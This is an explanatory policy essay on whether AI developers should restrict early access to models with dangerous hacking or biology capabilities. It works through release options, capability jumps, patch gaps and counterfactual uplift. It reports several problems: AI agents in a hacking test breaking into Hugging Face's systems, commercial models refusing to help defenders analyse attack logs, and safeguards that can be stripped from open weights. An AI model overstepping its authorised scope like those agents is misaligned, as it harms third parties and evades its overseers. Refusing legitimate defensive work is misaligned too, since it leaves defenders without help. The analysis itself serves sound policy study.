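# Restricting early access to dangerous AI capabilities, and the ethics of unequal access

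## Dangerous capabilities and the choice of who gets them first

Companies that build advanced AI models decide who may use them and for what. For most uses, such as translating a letter or tidying a spreadsheet, this is a commercial decision. It becomes a safety decision when the model has an ability that would let its user cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping to design a pathogen. Researchers call such an ability a dangerous capability. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued that developers must test for dangerous capabilities to make responsible decisions about training and release. OpenAI faced an early version of the decision about access in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in steps. The leading recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skill.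 Its maker, Anthropic, gave it to about fifty organisations in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, under a scheme that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out.

"Severe" has no agreed meaning, and OpenAI alone uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rulebook for the gravest risks, reserves the word for death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Many attacks meet the lower threshold but not the higher one, so the choice of threshold partly determines how often anyone has to consider access.

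OpenAI has a more concrete test for hacking. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also counts if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

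### One request, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider crash or take over a program, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a very simple way of looking for both. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and told the model, in effect, to "find a security flaw in this". In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the model found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash machines remotely. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

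Dual use here means that one capability serves both protection and attack, so the same request may come from either side. An OpenBSD maintainer would give an AI model the same instruction as an attacker and get the same answer, which the maintainer would use to repair the code and the attacker would use to crash machines running it. The term also has an older sense. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that US regulations apply it to goods with both commercial and military applications. That is a different distinction, because defenders and attackers can both be civilians, as a bank's security team and a bank robber are.

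A model is not always equally good at both uses. The research group Epoch AI warns against conflating finding vulnerabilities with developing exploits, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found many flaws in the Firefox browser, but when Carlini and colleagues had it turn them into exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits. General improvements in coding and reasoning produced the skill and also made the model better at patching. A developer trying to make a model better at repairing flaws may therefore also make it better at exploiting them.

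A similar problem arises in biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the way a virus's outer shell assembles. This skill is useful for designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

### Existing, obtaining and using

People arguing about release often conflate three claims: that a capability exists, that a particular person can obtain it, and that the person can use it to cause or prevent harm.

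A capability exists once some model has it, which a developer can establish in its own laboratory, but few people may be able to use it. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, only a few dozen organisations had access to it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists ways to get a capability without an account with the developer: stealing the model, training a rival on its answers (known as distillation), buying access through an intermediary, or using a comparable model from a competitor or another country. Any of these can supply a substitute if the resulting model is good enough for the task. A weaker model may be adequate for finding software flaws but useless for running an intrusion from start to finish.

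Commey allows for a delay between getting a model and using it effectively, and this delay may differ between attackers and defenders. For attackers, the model itself can shorten it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a flaw that would let an outsider run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Writing the exploit was the part that used to take an expert a lot of time. An attacker must still find a live target that has the flaw, get in unnoticed and do something worthwhile there.

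Defenders have more left to do once the model has found a flaw. Someone has to confirm the flaw and write a repair, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. At the April announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The search was only weeks old, so the figure is weak evidence of how many will eventually be patched, but it does show that repairs lag well behind discovery. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the usual lag between the release of a patch and its installation at weeks to months. Access to the model doesn't make a defender safer if it has nobody to install patches.

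### What a developer can do, and what it can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale, from fully closed to fully open, and describes a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk. In practice, a developer whose model has a dangerous capability can keep the model from everyone, give selected users access, release it to the public with safeguards, or publish its weights.

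A developer can release a withheld model later, but it cannot restore the time in which defenders might have used it. Withholding a model from everyone else also leaves the developer with access to it. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were running a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), a model that OpenAI had never released played a key role, and OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until a week after it happened. OpenAI has since deactivated that model, which removes any further danger from it but does not undo the intrusion.

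Admitting selected users creates asymmetric access, in which whoever controls a capability lets some people use it and not others. The model stays on servers that the developer or its partners run, and the developer can monitor use and close accounts. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends beginning with a small group of this kind, partly because the provider can then update or shut down every copy if a problem turns up. But the provider cannot take back what users already have, such as a list of flaws or a finished exploit. People who were not selected can also get in. Just Security reports that at least one group gained access to Mythos Preview without permission, through one of Anthropic's vendors.

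Release with safeguards gives the public the model and relies on technical measures to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. In practice this option overlaps with selective admission. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and gave Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, to vetted defenders. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and route them to a weaker model. By Anthropic's count, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In September, OpenAI similarly announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra but at first limited advanced hacking work with the model to a small group of testers (*Safety overview*, 2026).

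These filters are imprecise because the same request can serve attack or defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful, and classes a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous because a defender might have sent it. The classifiers still block such requests, along with a margin of requests that are probably innocent. Defenders outside the vetted group can therefore use the public model, but not to find vulnerabilities, which is the use they most want.

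A developer can switch off a hosted model even after deploying it to hundreds of millions of people, as Anthropic had to do three days after that launch. On 12 June, the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including the vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. The recall could not reach answers that users had already saved.

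Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run. Once people have copies, nobody can recall them. The developer cannot see who is using the model or for what, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. Commey still sees some value in default safeguards because they can deter casual misusers who would not bother to remove them. Permanence also benefits users, because no company or government can take the model away from them.

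A developer can also move through these options in order, starting with a few users and publishing the weights last. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, which is a reason to start with restricted access. How long to keep access restricted depends on what people lose by waiting and who those people are.

### Whose access matters

Selected defenders are the organisations to which the developer gives early access. Anthropic chose its first group, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, because so much of the world runs on their software, so a repair at Microsoft also protects people who have never heard of Mythos. In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original fifty or so (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

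Other defenders do the same kind of work without the tool. Just Security mentions schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford advanced defences, and European allies who were asking why a private American company was making decisions that so affected their national security. A government with a competent security agency could use the model immediately, but a hospital whose old systems have no patches available would gain little from access alone.

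Attackers differ just as much. Well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can look for substitutes, so a restriction may not delay them for long. Opportunistic attackers use what is cheap and easy to get. An unguarded public release would help them the most, because they have few other ways to get the capability and their number grows as access gets easier.

Bystanders neither use the model nor decide who gets access to it, but both careless release and excessive caution can harm them. For example, a hospital could lose its patients' records in an attack that a careless release made possible, or in one that exploited a flaw its software supplier could have found with access to the model.

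Real organisations do not always fit into just one of these groups. An intelligence service, for example, defends its own country's networks and breaks into other countries'. According to Just Security, China and Russia will probably fear that the United States and its allies will use the most advanced models in cyber operations against them. The Chinese government would therefore presumably see potential attackers on a list of trusted American defenders.

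Someone also has to decide which defenders get access, and so far developers have largely done so. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted Mythos Preview. By October 2026, Anthropic had a formal programme, with three tiers of access, that security teams can apply to join. Anthropic still limits a later model in the line, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted organisations.

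Whether restricting access in this way reduces harm depends on whom it delays, and for how long, compared with what they would have had anyway. In Commey's model, every policy from tightly controlled access to almost unrestricted open weights comes out best under some set of assumptions. There is little reason to restrict access if doing so does not reduce harm, but even if it does, it may still be wrong to give some people a means of protection and deny it to others. A hospital that is attacked while it waits for somebody else's patch could accept that the policy prevented more attacks than it allowed, and still object that it had no say in who was protected first.

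## Actions that make a dangerous capability available all at once

A capability jump is a large, rapid increase in what a group of people can do. A developer can keep a finished model private for months without changing what anyone outside the laboratory can do, then cause a jump by releasing it to the public. A model that has been on sale for a year can also cause a jump if its price collapses or someone finds a way past its safeguards.

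Developers can partly reverse some of these actions. A developer that releases a finished model after a long hold can close access again if it has kept the model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also restore safeguards lifted from a hosted model. Lifting safeguards may cause a larger jump in available capability than the public expects, because the model already has the skill. For example, Anthropic's *n days* reports that with safeguards off, the company's public models could turn published security patches into exploits, though less often than Mythos Preview could.

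A company can also reverse a price cut, as long as it alone sets the price. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of having different models attempt a long attack on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. A budget of $1,000 would therefore buy 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek got less far into the network, but on smaller tasks that both models solved every time, the costs were $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. An attacker limited mainly by money could therefore suddenly do much more, even if the best available models were no more skilled than before. No company could reverse this by raising the price, because anyone can run an open-weight model for the cost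 of the computing.

Nobody can take back published weights. The clearest recent case is GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai unveiled in August 2026. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks for safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic then tested the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for a part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from the public. Anyone with enough hardware could now download a model that came close to Mythos Preview on this one test.

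A published method can also cause a jump, because it changes what people can do with models they already have. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its June predecessor, GLM-5.2, and credited all the improvement to further training. If somebody published the full training method, well-equipped people with the older weights could try to reproduce the improvement. Publishing a method for weakening safeguards would have a similar effect. A developer can sometimes block such a method on a hosted model by changing the model, but it can't withdraw the method or change copies people have already downloaded.

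Theft of a model's weights is also irreversible, though at first it helps only the thieves. If they keep quiet, defenders may not know about the theft and so have no reason to hurry. If the thieves publish the weights, everyone else suddenly gains the capability too.

### Why the speed of arrival matters

A capability that arrives suddenly may do more harm than one that arrives gradually, even if the same people have it by the end of the year, because defences adjust at a limited rate. Software companies take about 63 days on average to remedy a flaw, a figure that Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use in *The Oracle's Gambit* to model how quickly patches spread. Patching is slow partly because a patch can itself break things, so security teams often have to test it first and then find a time to take the system offline (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026).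 Most cyberattacks already target known flaws that companies have not yet patched, and a sudden jump in capability adds to that backlog.

Even very capable defenders need months to change how they work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began using the most advanced AI models to look for flaws in February 2026. It moved to a faster release cycle in September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Governments have been no quicker. In June, leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk have slowed preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

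A large backlog may also be worse than its size suggests. Commey's model of release, introduced in the previous section, assumes that as attackers pull further ahead of defenders, each extra unit of the gap does more damage than the one before. The model doesn't measure this, but it's plausible. A team with five urgent repairs can start with the most dangerous, while a team with eighty has to leave some dangerous ones for later, and attackers can pick among them.

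The gradual arrival of a dangerous capability reduces harm only if a defence is possible and someone uses the extra time to build it. Otherwise, it just spreads the same harm over a longer period.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how pace and preparation interact. Suppose defenders can absorb 20 units of new capability a month, meaning they can find and repair whatever those units would let an attacker exploit. Each month ends with some number of units that are public but not yet absorbed, and the sum of these monthly numbers is the undefended exposure, in unit-months.

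A developer releases the capability to the public in four monthly steps of 25 units. Defenders fall five units further behind each month, so they are 5, 10, 15 and then 20 units behind. They catch up in month five, and the total exposure is 50 unit-months.

Now suppose the developer releases all 100 units at once, at the start of month four. If nobody has prepared, 80 units are undefended at the end of that month, then 60, 40 and 20 at the ends of the next three, for a total exposure of 200 unit-months. If defenders had private access from month one, they would have absorbed 60 units before the release and would absorb another 20 during month four. That would leave 20 units undefended for one month, an exposure of 20 unit-months.

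The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Public monthly steps | One jump, nobody prepared | One jump, private access first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Defenders absorb 25 units a month | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Defenders absorb 10 units a month | 300 | 450 | 210 |
| Private access reaches only half the defensive capacity | 50 | 200 | 90 |
| Capability grows for eight months instead of four | 200 | 900 | 60 |

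The exposure a step causes depends on its size relative to what defenders can absorb before the next one. If they can absorb 25 units a month, steps of 25 cause no exposure. If they can absorb only 10, every policy goes badly, and the choice between policies makes a smaller proportional difference.

Private access is worse than public release in steps when it reaches too few defenders. With these numbers, the two policies tie if the chosen defenders can handle 15 units a month, which is three quarters of the total capacity. Private access also depends on secrecy. If attackers stole the full capability at the start of month two, exposure under private access would rise from 20 to 120 unit-months, even if defenders kept working at full speed.

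If harm instead rises with the square of the backlog, the unprepared jump is sixteen times as bad as the public steps rather than four times. Squaring the backlog is one way to express Commey's idea that large gaps are disproportionately harmful.

The example may make the jump look worse than it would be, because it assumes that defenders don't speed up in response. If alarmed defenders doubled their pace from the month after the release, the unprepared jump would lead to 120 unit-months of exposure instead of 200. The example also treats early and late exposure as equally bad, although public steps give attackers something to use from month one and a hold gives them nothing until month four.

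### Does withholding store up a larger jump?

The case for frequent small releases follows from the first column of the table. Each release gives all defenders a manageable amount of work, including those no developer would think to invite to an early-access program. People also see how attackers misuse a weak version before a strong one is released. A developer that discovers a problem after a small release has less to undo than after a large one.

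AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that holding back a finished model can be harmful. A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it, including for research on the next model, so capability inside the company keeps rising while public access stays the same. When the hold ends, the public has to deal all at once with advances it could have met in several smaller steps. The last row of the table shows a version of this, in which doubling the length of the hold raises the exposure from 200 to 900 unit-months if nobody prepares.

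The post's main concern is a larger issue than hacking. Its author expects AI systems to automate AI research, and thinks that whichever model does this work inside a company will shape the goals of its successors. A safety test just before public release could then come too late, because a misaligned model would already have built the next one. The author also worries that a wide gap between internal and public models concentrates power, and therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months when the post appeared. The author tentatively thought it should have released the model soon after training, since the model did not seem to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

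The author concedes that delaying the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the short term, though the effect over the next one to five years is unclear. Public release also helps rivals with their own AI research, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside. A developer could instead always keep its public models well behind its internal ones, so that defenders stay ahead. The author objects that this would be expensive and take a lot of discipline, and that if the discipline failed, an unprepared public would face the jump in capability anyway.

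The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the public gains no new capabilities during a hold. Other developers keep releasing models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best downloadable ones only six to seven months behind in hacking. By the time a developer ends a long hold, its own release may therefore add less than the argument suggests. But the jump may then come from a rival's open weights, on a date the developer did not choose and without safeguards that anyone can enforce.

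A better reply is that defenders can prepare in private. Landolt and colleagues model this formally. A developer chooses how long defenders will have a new AI model to themselves, and defenders and attackers then race over each flaw in weekly rounds. Attackers need fewer steps because they can strike as soon as they have an exploit, while defenders still have to test a patch and get it installed. Attackers can also work out an exploit from the released patch. A better AI model raises the chance of completing each step in a given week.

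When attackers and defenders always had the same model, progress from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders barely better off. This is a problem for advocates of small public releases. Landolt and colleagues compared levels of capability, not how quickly they arrived, so they did not show that gradual release is as bad as a sudden jump. But even with a gradual release to everybody, attackers can still put new capabilities to use sooner than defenders can. When defenders got Mythos Preview 24 weeks before attackers, the frequency of attacks fell back to 0.27. Larger jumps in capability required longer head starts.

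These figures deserve some caution. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances of success from test results. The race covered at most three flaws at a time. Most importantly, attackers stayed one generation behind until the developer chose to release the model, so they could not steal it or download a rival's. In Commey's model, by contrast, early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute.

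Firefox is the best evidence that private preparation can work. Mozilla, working with Anthropic, first fixed 22 security bugs that researchers had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Then an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 more vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in a single release in April 2026, before the public could use the model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers, who used to profit from spending months of expert work on a single hidden bug, will lose some of that advantage if machines can find all such bugs cheaply.

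More work remained after April. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model that its researchers had used to find another 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Firefox engineer who says that Firefox had already been hardened with several generations of advanced models. So preparing for one model does not prepare a defender for the next, and defenders need private access again at each jump in capability. OpenAI repeated this step by giving GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers first.

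Private preparation is clearly better than a hold during which nobody prepares. Whether it's also better than frequent public releases depends on how much of the defensive work the chosen organisations can do. Giving one organisation access is enough to cover Firefox, but when thousands of separate businesses have to maintain their own software, the chosen organisations may do far less than the three quarters of the work that the invented example required. *Beware delaying public deployment* also values benefits that private access can hardly provide, such as wide public awareness of what AI can do. AI Futures Notes guesses that a limited release to partners misses most of the benefits of a public one, which looks too pessimistic for finding bugs in a browser.

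### When a security fix helps attackers

Fixes prepared in private eventually have to be released, because they protect nobody until users get them. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read its code, and developers sometimes publish a fix there before the next version of the browser reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who still have it. Attackers have done this for decades, but it used to take a lot of skill and speed.

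In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the danger with GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI. They gave the model only information that was available when each Firefox version came out. It built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Opening a malicious web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. None of the companies providing the model blocked the work.

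The $1,000 price excludes start-up costs. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder. About $100,000 of computing aimed at Google Chrome produced no successful attack. The study therefore shows a serious weakness in one browser at one point in time, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

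It does show that a protective act can cause a capability jump. Before Mozilla publishes a fix, an attacker has to find the flaw unaided. Afterwards, the task is much easier for anyone with a capable model and some money. The size of this jump depends on which models are available. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and Axios reported in June that the slowest of the model's eight Windows exploits took under six hours. At that point only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview. Once GLM-5.3 was available for download, publishing the same kind of fix became more dangerous.

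Using a restricted model to find and fix flaws can also help attackers who never had access to it, which complicates the case for private preparation. The model may find a flaw that the attackers' weaker model would have missed, and the published fix then reveals it. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to exploit flaws that more powerful models found, according to a Russian trade press article on Mozilla's plans (Antipov, 2026, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*). The article also reports that Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025.

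Leaving the flaw unfixed would not solve the problem, since a stronger public model may find it later. Defenders can instead shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation. In the model of Landolt and colleagues, attackers derive as much as 54 per cent of all exploits from released patches when there are two flaws to exploit. That share falls to zero if patches reach every user within about two weeks. Mozilla has halved its release cycle and now ships updates weekly. It also keeps the tests that accompany a fix secret until the fix is out, because they can reveal how the flaw works. Antipov reports that Mozilla plans to stagger repairs to different layers of the browser's defences, so that attackers can't learn about all the flaws they need at once, but Mozilla has not said when this will start.

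Weekly updates may still be too slow against an attack that takes less than two days to build. Nobody can withdraw a published fix or published weights, but the fix, unlike the weights, becomes less useful to attackers as people update their browsers. It stays useful indefinitely against computers that nobody updates.

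## What would have happened without the release

Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, attackers could use it to turn Firefox fixes into exploits, whether or not Anthropic ever released Mythos Preview to the public. Judging a release therefore means comparing what someone can do with it to what that person could have done by the same date without it. This difference is called counterfactual uplift.

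How much a release helps someone depends on who they are and when the effect is measured. Suppose a developer publishes a model in April, and a rival would have published an equally good one in December. As of June, an amateur hacker who relies on public models has gained a lot from the release. As of January, he has gained nothing, because he would have had the rival's model by then anyway. An intelligence service that stole a copy in March gains nothing on either date. Neither does a clinic with no security staff, because it can't use either model. An average across the three would hide that the only one to gain was an attacker.

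### Choosing the comparison

Policy papers more often use the term marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the risk that open release adds compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. Marginal risk is close to counterfactual uplift, but it usually refers to overall harm rather than one group's abilities, and it usually leaves out substitutes that would have arrived after release day.

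The estimated risk of releasing a model can depend on what the release is compared with. Early studies compared people who had a 2023 chatbot with people who had only the internet, and both groups found information about bioweapons at similar rates. Those chatbots are now obsolete, and a developer could not learn how a new model differs from last month's by comparing it with the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones. For example, a developer choosing between open weights and hosted access should compare the open model with a hosted one whose safeguards sometimes fail. Kapoor and colleagues also want analysts to anticipate new defences, some of which may use the released model.

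According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and proprietary models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow exponentially if developers use existing models as the baseline and justify each new model by how little risk it adds. If each release raises the total by 5 per cent, fifteen releases roughly double it, even though each increase looks small. The concern is strongest for open weights, because nobody can withdraw the earlier model used to justify the next.

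The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single developer can't undo its rivals' releases, so it has reason to compare its own release with what already exists. A regulator writing a rule for all releases should consider their combined effect.

### Preventing harm, postponing it and changing who causes it

Withholding a model prevents an attack if defenders repair the flaw before the attacker finds another adequate tool, or if he never finds one. It delays the attack if he gets a substitute in November and does then what he would have done in May. If he uses a rival developer's model in May, the hospital still loses the same records on the same day.

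Delaying an attack on a hospital by six months is worth something even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because the hospital's records stay safe for those months. But a developer that counts every attack that hasn't happened yet as prevented will overstate what it achieved. Its own misuse figures can also be misleading, because they fall when attackers switch to a rival's model, even though the victims are no better off.

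A single restriction may permanently deter amateurs, delay a criminal group by some months, and make no difference to a state that already has a similar model.

### Who is delayed

Commey models this mathematically. The model assumes that after a developer restricts access, each group without access finds a substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year. A rate of 0.2 means an average wait of five years, and a rate of 1.5 means eight months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and a rival's release, their rates add up.

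The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*). Let *q* stand for how much the capability adds to the group's abilities once it has it. Immediate release gives the group all of *q*. Under restriction the group has *q* only if it has found a substitute, which has a probability of 1 − exp(−λ*t*). So release raises the group's expected capability at time *t* by

*q* · exp(−λ*t*).

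In one of Commey's cases, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and *q* is 1 for both. After one year, release has added 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. Withholding looks attractive here because it denies attackers a lot of capability and defenders only a little.

Swapping the rates reverses the result. Release then adds 0.82 for defenders and 0.22 for attackers, and under restriction the average defender waits five years and the average attacker eight months. This is plausible if the attacker is an intelligence service that can steal the model or distil a copy, and the defender is a school district that can do neither.

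The date matters as much as the rates. The table gives the uplift from release for three groups, with *q* set to 1. The lowest rate is invented and represents people who have hardly any other way to get the capability.

| Rate of finding a substitute | Uplift after 6 months | Uplift after 1 year | Uplift after 3 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 a year | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 a year | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
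| 1.5 a year | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is cheap and public, belong in the top row. Commey sets their rate near zero, so a release gives them almost the full *q*, which restriction would withhold. This is the best argument for restricting a model that states can already match.

That argument weakens if somebody else publishes a comparable model, because opportunists then get it on the same day as everyone else. Commey's formula leaves out such common shocks because, in it, each group finds its substitute independently. GLM-5.3 was one such shock. About four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, amateurs who had made no effort to find a substitute could download one for attacking browsers, if they had the hardware.

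Groups also differ in what they can do with a model. In another of Commey's cases, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the capability. Release therefore adds slightly more for attackers than for defenders (0.68 against 0.61), even though defenders have more trouble finding a substitute.

These figures measure capability, not harm. To estimate harm, Commey weights each group's gain by the damage or protection that a unit of capability produces, and adds a penalty for releases that nobody can reverse. With the swapped rates, and opportunists added at 0.02, a year of release adds 0.82 for defenders and 1.20 for the two groups of attackers combined. If a unit of capability does as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in an attacker's, release does more harm than good, even before the penalty for irreversibility. If it does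 twice as much good, the good outweighs the harm, 1.64 to 1.20, before that penalty. Two people could therefore agree on every rate in the table and still disagree about release, because they disagree about how much protection defenders would get from the model.

If a state already has an adequate substitute, restriction takes nothing away from it. The case for restriction must then rest on stopping opportunists and preventing irreversible losses, and these benefits have to outweigh what defenders give up. Commey points to the aftermath of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, where the company's response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The attacker was an AI agent running with reduced safeguards, so the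 restrictions slowed only the defenders. This is a single incident, however, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much time defenders lose to them.

Nobody has measured the rates either. Commey's baseline uses 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, but these are illustrative assumptions. The gap between two models' release dates can't substitute for measured rates, since a group may need months to buy hardware and get a model working. So the formula can't settle whether Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview. But it does show that anyone who claims restriction gains time has to say whose time, and how long those people would otherwise have waited.

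### "If we do not release it, someone else will"

Developers can use low uplift as an excuse. If others will soon make the capability available anyway, the reasoning goes, a developer might as well do it now. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Someone else will make a comparable capability available.
2. They will do it soon, and for the same people.
3. Our release won't affect what they or anyone else does.
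4. If the outcome is the same either way, releasing is not wrong.

The prediction that another developer would build similar capabilities had good support in 2026. After the Mythos announcement, Just Security argued that restriction "only buys time", because OpenAI and Google would probably develop similar abilities and Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months. GLM-5.3 soon confirmed this, at least for browser exploits.

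The claim about timing and recipients is harder to establish. A rival that sells its model only to vetted customers doesn't replace a public release. Models of similar skill also find different flaws, as happened when OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in Firefox, so an attacker who already has one model benefits from a second.

Kuhn makes a similar point about jobs in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. Many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so turning down a job at one of them leaves it with one worker fewer. This weakens the argument that it's fine to work in a harmful industry because someone else would take the job. AI releases are more like those jobs than like a single vacancy, because one company's release doesn't use up a place that another company would have filled.

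A release can also change what others do. According to Just Security, Chinese companies caught up partly by distilling American models, so giving more people access to a model may speed up the development of the substitutes that the developer uses to justify the release. Rivals may also feel freer to publish once a respected company has done so.

The remaining premise is moral, and philosophers debated it long before language models existed. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague offers him work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him and that the job would otherwise go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously.

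If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thinks this leaves out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and the zealous chemist develops a weapon, the chemist has acted on his own plans. George didn't make him do it, even if George could have slowed him down.

Developers make a version of the colleague's argument when they say that a careful company should release a model with safeguards before a careless one releases something worse. But George keeps the zealot out by taking the job because only one person can have it, whereas a careful company's release doesn't stop the careless company from releasing its own model a month later. The developers' argument works only if the careful release somehow displaces the careless one, for instance by taking away the careless company's customers.

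Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, is more sympathetic to judging acts by their results, but he still challenges the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work. Someone can always be found to take a job as a hired killer, he notes, so an excuse that worked for the scientist would work for nearly everyone. His main reply is that the scientist has overlooked side effects. Refusing on principle can influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to do something useful and to campaign against the work. Small influences can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it.

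Glover concedes that side effects won't always be enough to make an act wrong. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do no harm by taking the job. A leading AI company is in a very different position, because other companies watch what it does and its release can set off a spiral of further releases.

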